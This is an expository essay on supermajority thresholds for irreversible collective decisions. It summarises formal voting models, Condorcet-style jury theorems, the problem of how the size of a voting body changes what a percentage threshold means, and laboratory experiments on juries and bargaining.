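The cheap project is good for the average voter. Under simple majority rule, people who do not yet benefit from it vote against it, hoping to adopt it later if it suits them. Under a two-thirds rule, this vote is probably their only chance to adopt it, so they vote for it and it passes unanimously. A higher threshold can therefore make voters less cautious and allow a project to pass that would have failed under simple majority rule.

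The second vote makes people too willing to approve the expensive project. Those who would benefit from it today expect to lose 0.10 overall if it passes. They vote for it anyway, because otherwise it may well pass in the second vote, when they might bear the cost without the benefit. Under a two-thirds rule they no longer fear this, so they vote against the project.

A higher threshold has a further advantage at the second vote. The best projects have usually passed already, so those that come back are worse than average and deserve a stricter test. If all costs are equally likely, Messner and Polborn prove, the best threshold lies between 7/11, or 63.6%, and two thirds. For 15 voters, their formulas give these average payoffs:

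| Votes needed out of 15 | With a second vote | Without a second vote |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.166 | 0.214 |
| 9 | 0.189 | 0.210 |
| 10 | 0.196 | 0.203 |
| 11 | 0.194 | 0.195 |
| 15 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

With a second vote, the best rule requires ten votes, and simple majority rule does worse than even unanimity. But the highest figure in the table, 0.214, is for a group that makes a final decision in one vote by simple majority. The option to wait can't make one person worse off, because that person can ignore it, but it can harm a group because every member votes with the next vote in mind. Messner and Polborn prove that in this version of the model, any group of more than five voters does worse with the option than without it, even with the best threshold.

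The group can avoid this loss by using different thresholds for the two votes. The best pair is close to a simple majority at the first vote and at least 63.6% at the second. Messner and Polborn doubt that this would often work, since people would argue about whether a revived proposal was really new. Still, the idea suits permanent commitments, whose supporters can otherwise keep trying until they win once. Raising the threshold after each failure would reduce that advantage.

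The model doesn't quite support the claim that irreversible choices need a supermajority because they are irreversible. Messner and Polborn also let voters repeal the project in the second period, with some probability that repeal is cheap and with the same threshold for repeal as for adoption. The best threshold stayed between 63.6% and 75%, and in their calculations it rose slightly as repeal became more feasible. When any majority can reverse the last one, whether a project is in force depends on who benefits at the moment and hardly at all on its cost. If decisions are hard to change, voters have to consider both periods. This is an argument for stable rules in general, and it would apply to an ordinary constitution as much as to a permanent commitment.

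The exact range of 63.6% to 66.7% matters only for small bodies. In a very large electorate of independent voters, the share who benefit is almost always close to half, so every threshold clearly above half gives nearly the same average payoff, about 0.188. The difference between nine votes and ten might matter to a council of 15 governments, but the model can't be used to choose between 60% and 90% for a vote of all humanity. The model also assumes that today's winners are no more likely than anyone else to win tomorrow. Messner and Polborn say it fits poorly where people already know their interests, as with job quotas for a particular ethnic group. The best threshold moves closer to a simple majority as tomorrow's interests more closely match today's.

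### A hurried member

Groups can also fail to wait because one member is in a hurry. *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012) models a group whose members watch evidence arrive and may vote at any moment for either of two options. The discussion ends when one option has enough votes.

Imagine three members under simple majority rule. One leans towards option A, one leans towards option B, and the third is so impatient that almost any decision now seems better than a good one later. The member who leans towards B would like to see more evidence. But if the evidence shifts slightly towards A, the other two may end the discussion by choosing A, so it is safer for this member to settle on B while the impatient member will still agree. The member who leans towards A has the same worry about B, so the group decides almost at once.

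In a larger group with a supermajority rule, one impatient member is less able to complete a winning coalition, and one very patient member can't hold up the decision forever unless the rule is unanimity. Chan and Suen don't think supermajorities are always better, since most members would choose simple majority rule if they differed only in patience or only in which option they prefer. The model is relevant to permanent commitments because impatience can also represent low stakes. Voters who care little about the distant future may be willing to settle the question early, which makes it risky for everyone else to wait.

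### Repeated votes on leaving

Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union required only a simple majority for change, as did the independence referendums in Quebec in 1995 and Scotland in 2014. Montenegro's 2006 independence referendum required 55%. In each case, a vote for the status quo allowed another vote later, while a vote for change would be hard or impossible to reverse. In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) ask which threshold suits such a choice. Unlike Messner and Polborn's model, which has two equally important periods, theirs has no last period and allows the future to matter more than the present.

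In each period, leaving is worth 1 to some voters and 0 to the rest, while staying is worth 0.5 to everyone. The share who would benefit from leaving varies at random with events such as a recession or a refugee crisis, and each voter's own position also changes at random. If the voters choose to stay, they vote again in the next period. Once they choose to leave, they can't return. If they could, simple majority rule would be best.

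The best threshold depends on *w*, the weight voters give to each period relative to the one before. If every share of beneficiaries from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the best threshold *q* satisfies *q* − 0.5 = *wq*²/2. The left side is the average voter's gain this period from leaving when a share *q* would benefit. The right side is the value of being able to choose a better moment later.

| Weight on the next period | Best threshold for leaving |
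|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 67% |
| 0.96 | 83% |
| 0.99 | 91% |

These thresholds are high because, in this example, leaving and staying are equally good in the long run. Leaving at a popular moment brings an advantage for only one period, so patient voters should wait for a large one. The table doesn't apply to commitments whose benefits last for centuries, so it isn't a general guide to permanent rules.

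If leaving is usually harmful, it may be best never to leave. If only 40% of voters benefit on average, leaving lowers the average voter's payoff by 0.1 per period in the long run. Even if everyone would benefit today, that permanent loss outweighs the immediate gain of 0.5 once *w* exceeds about 0.83.

Voters may leave quickly even when they all agree that it would be best never to leave. Suppose that 20% of voters would benefit from leaving in five periods out of ten, 55% in four, and 80% in one. The average is again 40%, and *w* is 0.9. A voter who would benefit today gains 0.5 by leaving now. If nobody will ever vote to leave, staying is worth 0.9 more from the next period onwards, so this voter prefers to stay.

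But suppose the same voter expects others to vote for their immediate interests. Under simple majority rule, the country will then leave within about two periods anyway. Staying now adds only about 0.25 in future benefits, less than the 0.5 gained by leaving today, so the voter votes to leave. Everyone else who would benefit today reasons the same way, so the expectation comes true.

Under a two-thirds rule, even voters who followed their immediate interests would leave in only one period out of ten. Staying would then be worth about 0.62 more in the future, which outweighs the 0.5 gain from leaving today, so even those who would get that gain vote to stay. The threshold stops narrow majorities and also removes a reason to leave now rather than wait.

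Moldovanu and Rosar also find that a threshold that is too low can do far more harm than one that is too high. In the same example, the average voter loses about 0.7 in total from leaving quickly when *w* is 0.9, and about 9.7 when *w* is 0.99. This loss grows without limit as the future becomes more important. Where leaving is usually beneficial, the loss from too high a threshold stays below 1 even when voters care about the future almost as much as the present, because people who would lose from leaving today expect to benefit later. If the threshold would probably delay the change for a long time, some of them start voting to leave.

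That limit on the harm from a high threshold depends on opponents expecting to change sides. An industry that will lose from a ban in every period has no reason to give way, so a high threshold could let it delay a beneficial ban indefinitely. The finding is therefore a good reason to fear hasty commitments when interests change often, but a weaker one when the same minority always loses.

The case for a supermajority also depends on the electorate being fairly polarised. Moldovanu and Rosar give an example in which only a fifth of voters feel strongly and most of the others are nearly indifferent. The middle voter then has milder views than the average, and simple majority rule is best. When at least half of the voters feel strongly, the middle voter is too eager to leave, and a supermajority is best.

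### Two-sided thresholds and second votes

Nigel Farage, who campaigned to leave the European Union, said before the 2016 referendum that a 52% to 48% vote to stay would be "unfinished business", but that a two-thirds vote would end the matter. Moldovanu and Rosar model a rule of this kind, in which either side wins permanently if it reaches the threshold, and otherwise people vote again in the next period.

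If it is best never to leave and voters care enough about the future, they never choose to leave under the two-sided rule, whatever the threshold. In periods when most people would lose from leaving, voters have a chance to make staying permanent by voting for it. Staying is therefore no longer just a short delay before an inevitable exit, so even those who would benefit from leaving today prefer to stay. The exact threshold matters less, and setting it too low no longer does a very different amount of harm from setting it too high. If leaving is sometimes best, though, the threshold matters as much as before.

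A two-sided rule treats adoption and rejection more alike, which may make the rule easier to accept. But it works only if a group can bind itself never to adopt the proposal, so people who only want to stop a hasty commitment would have to risk an irreversible rejection.

Another method is to require the supporters of an irreversible change to win twice in a row, which is close to the two majority votes that Schwartzberg recommends. *Brexit* (2019), the earlier version of Moldovanu and Rosar's paper, found that this prevents quick exits without needing exactly the right threshold. But it can also delay a change that people ought to make.

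Requiring two consecutive votes mainly delays proposals whose support fluctuates. When support is steady, the second vote adds only one period. If supporters instead win a majority in half of all periods, independently each time, they need two periods on average to win once and six to win twice in a row. If they reach a threshold in only one period in ten, again independently, they need 10 periods on average to reach it once and 110 to reach it twice in a row.

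A second vote is more useful if people learn something after the first. In *Voting once or voting twice?*, Rose argues for double referendums and treats the 2016 British vote as a warning against deciding a principle without considering how a government will carry it out. A second vote on the negotiated terms would have let people judge a specific proposal, much as the imaginary group in the first example learns whether its commitment is worth +1 or −0.6.

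People can sometimes make the choice less final. Niesen and Patberg argue in *After Brexit, the UK should have a democratic right of return* that democratic decisions must be reversible and that Britain should be able to rejoin the EU. In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, an exit that voters could reverse freely would need no more than a simple majority. A right of return, where possible, protects people on both sides who change their minds, while a higher threshold protects only those who want to stay.

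### A required lead that changes as votes arrive

Organisers of a single vote also have to decide how long to keep it open. If most people haven't voted yet, an early lead may not reflect what the whole electorate wants. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova, October 2026) works out how large a lead should be enough to end a vote early.

In one model, every member of a finite electorate has a fixed preference for or against a proposal, and votes arrive at random times before a deadline. Each day, an organiser can carry out whichever option is ahead or wait for more votes. The organiser is rewarded for choosing what the majority of the whole electorate wants and penalised for every day of delay.

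Their main theorem is that the best rule sets one required lead for each combination of date and turnout. The organiser should stop if the actual lead is at least that large and otherwise continue. Higher stakes raise the required lead. If the flow of new votes never increases, the required lead for a given turnout never rises as the deadline approaches. Once everyone has voted, any lead is enough to stop.

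There is no simple formula for the exact lead, but Bhatt and colleagues give an approximation that becomes accurate in large electorates. If *s* people have voted and the organiser expects a final turnout of *S*, the square of the lead must be at least *Ks*(1 − *s*/*S*). The number *K* grows with the ratio of the reward to the daily cost of delay. For a ratio of 100,000, *K* is about 18. With an expected turnout of 159, the rule gives these requirements:

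| Votes so far | Narrowest result that ends the vote | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 50 | 38 to 12 | 76% |
| 100 | 63 to 37 | 63% |
| 140 | 79 to 61 | 56% |

Bhatt and colleagues tested a version of the rule on Polkadot, a blockchain network whose members vote on spending and software changes. Polkadot's own rule already lowers its approval and turnout requirements over 28 days. They kept 952 referendums with usable records out of 1,824 between June 2023 and October 2025. They set the tested rule's parameters on the earlier half, then replayed the votes of the later half in the order they had arrived.

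| Error tolerance | Decisions that differed from the final majority | Median time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6% | 22 days |
| 5% | 5.2% | 20 days |
| 2% | 1.7% | 15 days |
| 1% | 1.3% | 11.5 days |

With a 2% tolerance, the rule ended the median referendum on day 11, when about 60% of the eventual voters had taken part. This is strong evidence that early votes on Polkadot usually predict later ones. But Bhatt and colleagues counted every account equally, while Polkadot gives more weight to votes from people who hold more tokens and agree to lock them up for longer. The actual outcome differed from the majority of accounts in about 17% of referendums. The replay also assumes that the new rule wouldn't change when supporters vote relative to opponents. An organised minority might rush to vote first, or wait until the required lead had fallen.

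The supermajority in this model makes up for missing votes. Once everyone has voted, the model gives no reason to require two thirds, because the organiser's only aim is to find out what the majority wants now. Higher stakes don't change that, and they raise the required lead only slowly. Making the reward a thousand times larger raises the lead required after 100 votes from 26 to 34. For a permanent commitment, saving two weeks is worth very little, so the organiser should keep the vote open until the deadline. The model gives everyone a fixed preference, so it doesn't address whether voters will still want the commitment in 50 years.

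### Expiry, persuasion and later generations

In the models with repeated votes, people who wait face the same choice again, and the status quo is no worse than before. In practice, the option to commit can expire. In the first example, if there is a chance *e* that the commitment will be unavailable next year, waiting is worth 0.5(1 − *e*), which is still better than committing now as long as *e* is below 60%. Supporters of early deals about AI can cite this kind of risk as a reason not to wait.

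Waiting can also do harm. In the same example, if a year's delay does harm of 0.3 or more, it cancels the whole option value. With both a 30% chance of expiry and harm of 0.2, waiting is worth 0.35 − 0.2, or 0.15, and the group should commit now, although neither problem alone would justify doing so. If a temporary rule can serve in the meantime, the group does not need to commit yet.

The models also assume that preferences change by chance, with nobody campaigning, advertising or controlling the news. In practice, people who want a commitment can spend the intervening year persuading everyone else. If they persuade next year's voters to adopt it whatever the evidence shows, waiting is worth 0.2, the same as committing at once. Adopting a policy can change preferences too. Messner and Polborn mention that people may respond to an environmental rule by buying smaller cars, which makes the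 rule cheaper for them later, but leave this out of their model.

Even voters who learn new facts may not change their votes. DCU Brexit Institute's *Would British citizens vote differently now that they know more* reports a survey from two years after the Brexit referendum, in which only 8.7% of Leave voters and 5.7% of Remain voters said they would vote differently. People whose expectations had changed were no more likely than anyone else to say they would switch, possibly because both sides had come to identify strongly with their choice. The referendum was close enough, at 52% to 48%, that changes of that size could still have produced a near tie. But if people mostly keep their side whatever they learn, a second vote adds much less than the models suggest.

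Messner and Polborn's voters live through both periods, and Moldovanu and Rosar's live for ever. Real voters won't see most of the effects of a permanent commitment, and the models don't determine how much weight later generations should get. Suppose each period lasts 25 years and a voter has an even chance of surviving to the next. If that voter cares only about personal gains and losses, *w* is at most 0.5, and the best threshold in the earlier table is 59%. Someone who gives later generations almost the same weight as the living would set *w* at 0.99 and choose 91%.

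Living voters also can't stand in for later generations in the way that early voters on Polkadot stood in for late ones. The living aren't a random sample of everyone the commitment will ever affect. They share the beliefs and circumstances of one period, and even a 95% vote may show only how widely these are shared. If they were a random sample, the formula of Bhatt and colleagues would require a lead of only about 4,300 among a million votes, or 50.2%.

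## Whether a larger majority is better evidence

Today's voters can't know what later generations will want, but their vote might still be evidence of what is true or right, which would matter to those generations too. If a 90% vote were much stronger evidence than a 51% vote, a very large majority could justify entrenching a rule because the rule would be unlikely to be a mistake. The standard mathematical model supports this idea less than most people would expect.

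### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about jury decisions in 1785. Theorems of this kind are the technical core of arguments that democracy tends to make good decisions, according to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. Condorcet's version applies to a question with two possible answers, one of which is right, such as whether a defendant is guilty. It makes these assumptions:

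- Competence. Every voter has the same probability, *p*, of choosing the right answer, and *p* is above one half.
- Symmetry. That probability is the same whichever answer is right, so jurors recognise guilt and innocence equally well.
- Independence. Given the right answer, one voter's mistake makes nobody else's mistake more or less likely.

Under these assumptions, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 58% of the time with 101 voters, 74% with 1,001 and 98% with 10,001. Random mistakes largely cancel out in a large group, so even a slight tendency towards the right answer is usually enough to produce a correct majority.

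The theorem also implies that if each voter is right only 49% of the time, a large electorate will almost certainly choose the wrong answer. Condorcet took this possibility seriously, warning that members of a very large assembly would often combine "great ignorance with many prejudices" (quoted in List 2003, *What is special about the proportion?*).

### Why the lead counts and the percentage doesn't

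Condorcet's theorem gives the probability, before anyone has voted, that the majority will be right. Someone who wants to entrench a rule because it won 70% of the vote needs to know the probability that the rule is right given that result. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List 2004) shows that, under Condorcet's assumptions, that probability depends on the number of votes by which one side is ahead, not on the percentage.

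Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. A yes vote is then 1.5 times as likely if the proposal is right as if it is wrong, so each yes vote multiplies the odds in the proposal's favour by 1.5. Each no vote divides them by 1.5, so a yes and a no cancel out and only the lead matters. In general, if each voter is right with probability *p*, a lead of *m* votes multiplies the odds by (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*m*.

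A vote of 60 to 40 among 100 people and a vote of 510 to 490 among 1,000 both have a lead of 20. If the proposal was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, the odds that it is right after either vote are 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1. In List's example, a jury vote of 12 to 0 is weaker evidence than a vote of 507 to 493, because the first has a lead of 12 and the second a lead of 14.

The result also depends on how likely the proposal was to be right before the vote, which Condorcet's original formula left out. If that chance was only one in a thousand, a lead of 20 votes raises it to about 77%.

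A group that wants to be 99% sure before it acts should therefore require a fixed lead in votes. If voters are right 60% of the time and the proposal starts at even odds, a lead of 12 votes is enough.

| Votes cast | Narrowest sufficient result | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 to 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 56 to 44 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 506 to 494 | 50.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,006 to 499,994 | 50.0006% |

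Higher stakes make little difference to the lead a group needs. To be 99.9999% sure, it needs a lead of 36 votes. List concludes that anyone who accepts Condorcet's model and defends supermajorities as a way of finding the truth should stop writing percentages into constitutions. When the United States had 13 states, three quarters meant ten states, a lead of seven. Among 50 states, a vote of 29 to 21 would give a slightly larger lead, but the Constitution now requires 38 states.

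The same arithmetic applies to repeal. Suppose 100 people adopt a rule by 67 to 33, and years later another 100 vote 60 to 40 to repeal it. If everyone is equally competent and the question hasn't changed, the two votes together favour the rule by 14, which is a reason to keep it for now. But if a third group also votes 60 to 40 for repeal, the combined lead is six against the rule. A two-thirds repeal threshold would still keep it in force, because the threshold applies to each vote separately. Under a permanent commitment, the later votes would not count at all, even though later voters have seen the rule in operation and may be better able to judge it.

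### When the percentage does matter

List's result assumes that everyone knows how competent the voters are. Romeijn and Atkinson's *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* (2009) compares a jury that votes 10 to 0 with one that votes 56 to 44. The second has the larger lead in votes, so on Condorcet's assumptions it is better evidence. But a unanimous vote suggests that the jurors found the question easy, and a close vote that they found it hard.

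Their model starts by treating every level of competence from 50% to 100% as equally likely, then revises that estimate using the vote itself. The table shows the results of both models for three votes, each with a lead of 20.

| Result | Chance the majority is right, if voters are known to be right 60% of the time | Chance the majority is right, if their competence is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 99.97% | 98% |
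| 510 to 490 | 99.97% | 74% |
| 500,010 to 499,990 | 99.97% | 51% |

Romeijn and Atkinson's model fits common sense better, but it doesn't justify a fixed percentage either. The strength of the evidence depends roughly on the lead in votes divided by the square root of the total number of votes. A 60% majority among 100 voters is therefore about as convincing as 53% among 1,000 or 50.1% among a million.

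In *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, Goodin and Estlund (2004) also drop the assumption that voters do better than chance. If a large electorate splits 60 to 40, each voter was either about 60% or about 40% likely to be right, and people must decide which is more believable. It is easy to believe that voters did slightly worse than chance after a 50.1 to 49.9 vote, but it may be hard to believe that they were only 30% likely to be right after a 70 to 30 vote. Larger majorities are therefore more persuasive to people who already trust the voters, while anyone who suspects a widespread prejudice can reasonably become more suspicious as the majority grows.

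The percentage can also matter when voters are better at recognising one answer than the other, as List shows by dropping the symmetry assumption. A strong enough bias of this kind gives perhaps the best statistical argument for a supermajority. Suppose voters approve good proposals 80% of the time and bad ones 55% of the time. A large electorate would pass both kinds by simple majority, but only the good ones under a two-thirds rule. Rappaport's claim that special interests push spending laws through too easily has this form. But using this argument requires knowing the direction and size of the bias. If voters approved good proposals 45% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, the best threshold would be below one half.

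List also looked for conditions under which the percentage alone would determine how likely a majority is to be right. If the other assumptions hold, each voter's chance of being right must fall as the group grows, following the formula 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*/*n*)), where *n* is the number of voters and *k* is a constant. With *k* = 10, voters are right 70% of the time in a group of 12 and 52.5% of the time in a group of 100. For the same *k*, if both options were equally likely to be right beforehand, a two-thirds majority has a 96.6% chance of being right whatever the group's size.

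People may take less care when their votes matter less, so competence might fall as groups grow, but List had no evidence that it follows this formula. If it did, the jury theorem would no longer hold. The correct side's expected lead would stay at about five votes however large the group became, so a group of thousands would almost never produce a two-thirds majority.

### Error rates under different rules

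Even if a larger percentage isn't better evidence, a group might want a supermajority rule because making a bad permanent commitment is worse than missing a good one. Goodin and List compare voting rules by the standard of proof they apply. Simple majority rule adopts whichever answer is more likely to be right, as a civil court does, while a supermajority rule requires stronger evidence, as a criminal court does before it convicts.

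Goodin and List define these rules by the required lead in votes. The more familiar percentage rules behave very differently as an electorate grows. Voters in the table are assumed to be right 60% of the time and to make errors independently.

| Voters | Rule | Good proposals that fail | Bad proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Simple majority | 27% | 27% |
| 9 | Two thirds | 52% | 10% |
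| 99 | Simple majority | 2% | 2% |
| 99 | Two thirds | 90% | Under 0.001% |
| 999 | Simple majority | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 999 | Two thirds | Over 99.99% | Under 0.001% |

With nine voters, the two-thirds rule blocks more good proposals but passes fewer bad ones, which may be worthwhile. With 999, it blocks nearly every good proposal and stops almost no additional bad ones. As List explains, a large electorate reliably passes good proposals only if each voter's competence is above the threshold. Requiring a lead of 13 votes instead avoids this problem. With 99 voters, this rule blocks 21% of good proposals and passes fewer than 0.1% of bad ones. With 999, it makes almost no errors of either kind.

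A strict threshold can also change how people vote. List cites a 1998 model by Feddersen and Pesendorfer in which juries that must be unanimous convict more innocent defendants and acquit more guilty ones than juries under several less demanding rules. Under unanimity, a juror's vote to convict changes the verdict only if everyone else also votes to convict. A juror who recognizes this may treat the others' votes as proof of guilt and ignore private doubts.

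### Billions of votes and shared mistakes

Suppose four billion people vote on a permanent commitment and 50.1% support it, a lead of eight million votes. If each voter has just a 50.1% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the odds that the majority is right are x to one, where x is a number with nearly 14,000 digits. Yet few people would accept so narrow a vote as proof of which side was right in a dispute over religion or liberty.

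California's votes on same-sex marriage show the problem with the calculation. Voters approved the ban in 2008 by about 600,000 votes and removed it in 2024 by more than three million. On Condorcet's assumptions, each result was practically certain to be right, even though they were opposite answers to much the same question. Either voters' errors weren't independent, or many voters did worse than chance, or the question didn't have the kind of correct answer that the theorem assumes.

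Goodin and Estlund give the US Senate's vote on the Gulf of Tonkin resolution as an example of shared error. In 1964, the Senate authorised military force in Vietnam with only two senators opposed. Senators are unlikely to be right 98% of the time on such questions, or only 2% of the time. Goodin and Estlund think the senators most likely relied on the same false information from President Johnson. In that case, the near-unanimous vote amounted to little more than one piece of evidence.

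Suppose all voters rely on one report, which has a 90% chance of being accurate. If the report is wrong, most voters will be wrong too, so the majority can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many people vote. A 95% vote shows that a larger share of voters believed the report than a 60% vote does. This makes it better evidence that the majority is right only if people are more likely to believe accurate reports than misleading ones.

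Even a weak correlation between voters' mistakes limits how reliable a large vote can be. If the correlation between any two voters' mistakes is only 0.01, the average of a billion votes is about as reliable as the average of 100 independent votes. More voters improve the evidence only if they bring different information or make different mistakes. If digital minds could vote, a million copies of one mind would therefore add very little.

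Some questions may have no right answer for voters to find. List distinguishes using a supermajority to find the truth from using it to protect minorities, which doesn't require a right answer. If a dispute is only about what people want, a larger majority shows that more people want the rule. That matters when comparing supporters' gains with opponents' losses, but it isn't evidence that people who want something else should accept the result.

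### The denominator problem

The size of an electorate also affects how hard a given percentage of votes is to reach. Dixon and Holden (2011), in *Constitutional Amendment Rules*, call this the denominator problem and illustrate it with coin tosses. If each member of a body is equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance of a two-thirds majority falls quickly as the body grows.

| Members | Chance of a two-thirds majority |
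|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 6 | 34% |
| 12 | 19% |
| 24 | 8% |
| 100 | Under 1% |

A few people's individual views can easily make a vote lopsided in a small body, but in a large one those differences average out and the result stays close to the underlying balance of opinion. Larger bodies also need more time to debate and bargain, which Buchanan and Tullock counted among decision costs.

Dixon and Holden (2009), in *Amending the Constitution*, had already built this effect into a model of the best threshold. In the model, people choose a threshold before they know their preferences. Each then receives a random favourite policy between 0 and 1, and their losses grow at an increasing rate as the actual policy moves away from it. A coalition that reaches the threshold can replace the status quo. A low threshold risks "oppression", in which a change helps most people slightly but hurts a few badly,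 while a high one risks "blocking", in which a few people stop a change that would help many.

In an example with five voters, simple majority rule is best if the worst possible policy is up to about 15 times as bad for a voter as that voter's favourite. Above that, an 80% threshold is best until the ratio reaches about 8,000, and then unanimity is best. When the ratio is about 150, a group of three should require unanimity and a group of five only 80%. Dixon and Holden prove that the best threshold generally falls as the number of voters grows, because each person is less likely to end up in an oppressed minority and a small group is more likely to block change.

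They then assume that the US Constitution's amendment thresholds were right in 1789 and calculate the equivalents for 2008.

| Voting body | Members in 1789 | Members in 2008 | Original threshold | Equivalent in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 26 | 100 | 67% | 59% |
| House | 65 | 435 | 67% | 53% |
| States | 13 | 50 | 75% | 62% |

A rough calculation for the states gives nearly the same answer. Random variation in a vote share shrinks with the square root of the number of voters, so four times as many voters should halve the amount by which the threshold exceeds 50%. The number of states has almost quadrupled, which would reduce the excess from 25 points to about 13 and the threshold to 63%. By Dixon and Holden's figure, 31 states would have been enough to ratify the Equal Rights Amendment. The Constitution required 38, and 35 had ratified it by its deadline.

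Dixon and Holden acknowledge that real voters may not decide independently and that legislators may vote differently if they expect an amendment to fail. The lack of independence is a serious problem for Congress, where party members often vote together. In a chamber of 435 members divided into two disciplined parties, a vote can reflect something closer to two independent judgments than 435.

To test the effect, Dixon and Holden collected yearly data on constitutional amendments in 41 American states. States with larger lower houses amended their constitutions less often. They report that one standard deviation more members, about 73, went with 0.27 fewer amendments a year, a reduction of 14.6%. But a coefficient in the kind of regression they used normally measures a proportional change, which would make the reduction about 23%.

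The best evidence for their explanation is that house size made little difference where legislators could propose amendments by simple majority. This fits the coin-toss example, in which a simple majority isn't much harder to reach in a larger body. But house sizes hardly changed within each state, so the study mostly compares different states, whose politics may differ in other ways that affect amendments. Amendments were also rarer under a 60% legislative threshold than under a two-thirds one, which is hard to explain by the thresholds alone.

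Dixon and Holden suggest that constitutions could use a sliding scale, with a threshold that falls as the voting body grows. Such a scale becomes absurd when applied to all humanity. By the square-root calculation, a two-thirds threshold for 26 senators would be equivalent to about 50.001% for four billion voters. Condorcet's theorem led to a similar conclusion because it, too, treats voters as independent.

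Dixon and Holden expected population to have little effect on popular votes, because individual differences average out in any large electorate, and their yearly data showed no significant effect. In an electorate that large, the difficulty of reaching two thirds depends on how much overall opinion shifts. Suppose support averages 50% and common influences, such as news or a war, shift it with a standard deviation of 10 points. Support will then reach two thirds about 5% of the time, whether a million people vote or a billion. If the standard deviation is 5 points, that happens less than 0.05% of the time. A threshold is therefore easiest to reach when the same influences move many people at once, which is also when they are most likely to make the same mistake.

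## Laboratory experiments and records of constitutional amendment

Most of the models in the last three sections assume that people vote in a particular way under each threshold. Experimenters can test these assumptions by assigning thresholds to small groups and paying people according to the result, but the payments are only a few pounds or dollars. Records of constitutional amendment cover decisions with far higher stakes. However, countries choose their own amendment rules, so it is hard to separate a rule's effects from the reasons for choosing it.

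### Jurors who adapt to the rule

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicted that jurors under a unanimity rule would ignore their own doubts and convict more innocent people. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested this in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* with groups of three and six. Each group had to work out which of two jars the experimenters had chosen, one representing a guilty defendant and the other an innocent one. Each member privately drew a ball, which pointed to the right jar 70% of the time, and then voted. Conviction required either a simple majority or a unanimous vote.

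People adapted to the rule. Under unanimity, members whose own ball pointed to innocence still voted to convict about 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. But contrary to the model's prediction, groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under simple majority rule.

Part of the explanation is that people adapted less than the model predicted. In a group of six that must be unanimous to convict, the model predicts that members whose ball suggests innocence will still vote to convict 65% of the time, which would convict 19% of innocent defendants. The observed rate was 48%, which would convict about 7% if every member whose ball suggested guilt voted to convict. Real voters also make mistakes, and under unanimity one mistaken vote to acquit is enough to save an innocent defendant. But under that voting pattern the group would convict only 36% of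 guilty defendants, compared with 74% if four votes were enough and everyone followed their own ball. Someone who mainly fears adopting a bad permanent commitment might accept the lower conviction rate.

Real juries and legislatures also talk before they vote. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules in groups of nine, with and without discussion. The rules produced clearly different results without discussion, much as theory predicted, but discussion reduced the differences and led to better decisions under every rule.

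Suppose each of nine members has evidence that is right 70% of the time and votes on that evidence alone. A good proposal then passes 90% of the time if it needs five votes, 73% if it needs six and 4% if it needs all nine. If the members share their evidence before voting, they can all vote for whichever answer most of it favours, and they will be right 90% of the time under any of the three rules.

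So the choice between a simple majority and two thirds may matter less than whether people exchange information before they vote. That supports Schwartzberg's preference for slow procedures over high thresholds. But the result depends on members having different evidence and being willing to share it. Billions of voters can't hold one conversation, and discussion can't correct a mistake everyone took from the same source.

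### Holding out for a better share

Buchanan and Tullock's cost model assumes that people bargain harder when each of them has a veto. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested this with 48 Oxford students in groups of three. One member proposed a division of £20 and all three voted on it. If the proposal failed, the sum shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half the students were in groups that needed two votes to pass a proposal, and the other half were in groups that needed all three.

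In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Some difference was likely even if members behaved the same way under both rules, because three people are less likely to agree than two. But members were also more likely to refuse comparable offers under unanimity. When offered roughly what they could expect from the next round, they refused 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. A member who refuses under majority rule risks getting nothing, since the other two can make a deal without them.

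In the last ten of the experiment's fifteen periods, more than three quarters of the proposals under majority rule gave one member nothing. Under unanimity, almost all proposals gave everyone at least 30%. The extra delay under unanimity was cheap by comparison. Each failed round cost a tenth of the money, so the additional first-round failures would cost a group less than 2% of the £20 on average. Delaying a permanent ban on a serious wrong could do much more harm.

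Buchanan and Tullock also expected vetoes to cause more trouble as groups grew. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), Miller and Vanberg found that larger groups took longer to agree under both majority rule and unanimity, and that unanimity caused more delay in both small and large groups. But the gap between the rules was no wider in the large groups. This is mild evidence against that part of the theory, although even the larger groups were much smaller than a parliament.

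### When waiting is worth more

In Miller and Vanberg's experiment, delay was always wasteful, so a rule that caused more of it would necessarily look inefficient. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, gave groups of three a reason to wait. They could divide $24 at once or hold out for a later round, when the sum was equally likely to be $24 or $48. After each round without agreement, the game had a 20% chance of ending with nothing for anyone.

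A group that always held out for $48 could expect $32 on average, so waiting was better for the group. But under majority rule, two members could split the $24 immediately and take $12 each, which is more than a third of $32, leaving the third member with nothing. Under unanimity, at least one member would have to accept $8 or less if the group divided the $24 immediately, and that member would have good reason to refuse.

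When the smaller sum was $24 and the larger was $48, groups put off an agreement 80% of the time under unanimity and 54% under majority rule. When the larger sum was $96, they did so 95% and 73% of the time. In the $48 version, members were about equally likely to propose dividing the smaller sum under either rule, so the difference came almost entirely from the voting. Groups rejected 58% of these proposals under unanimity and only 7% under majority rule. Almost half of the rejections under unanimity were due to one person's vote.

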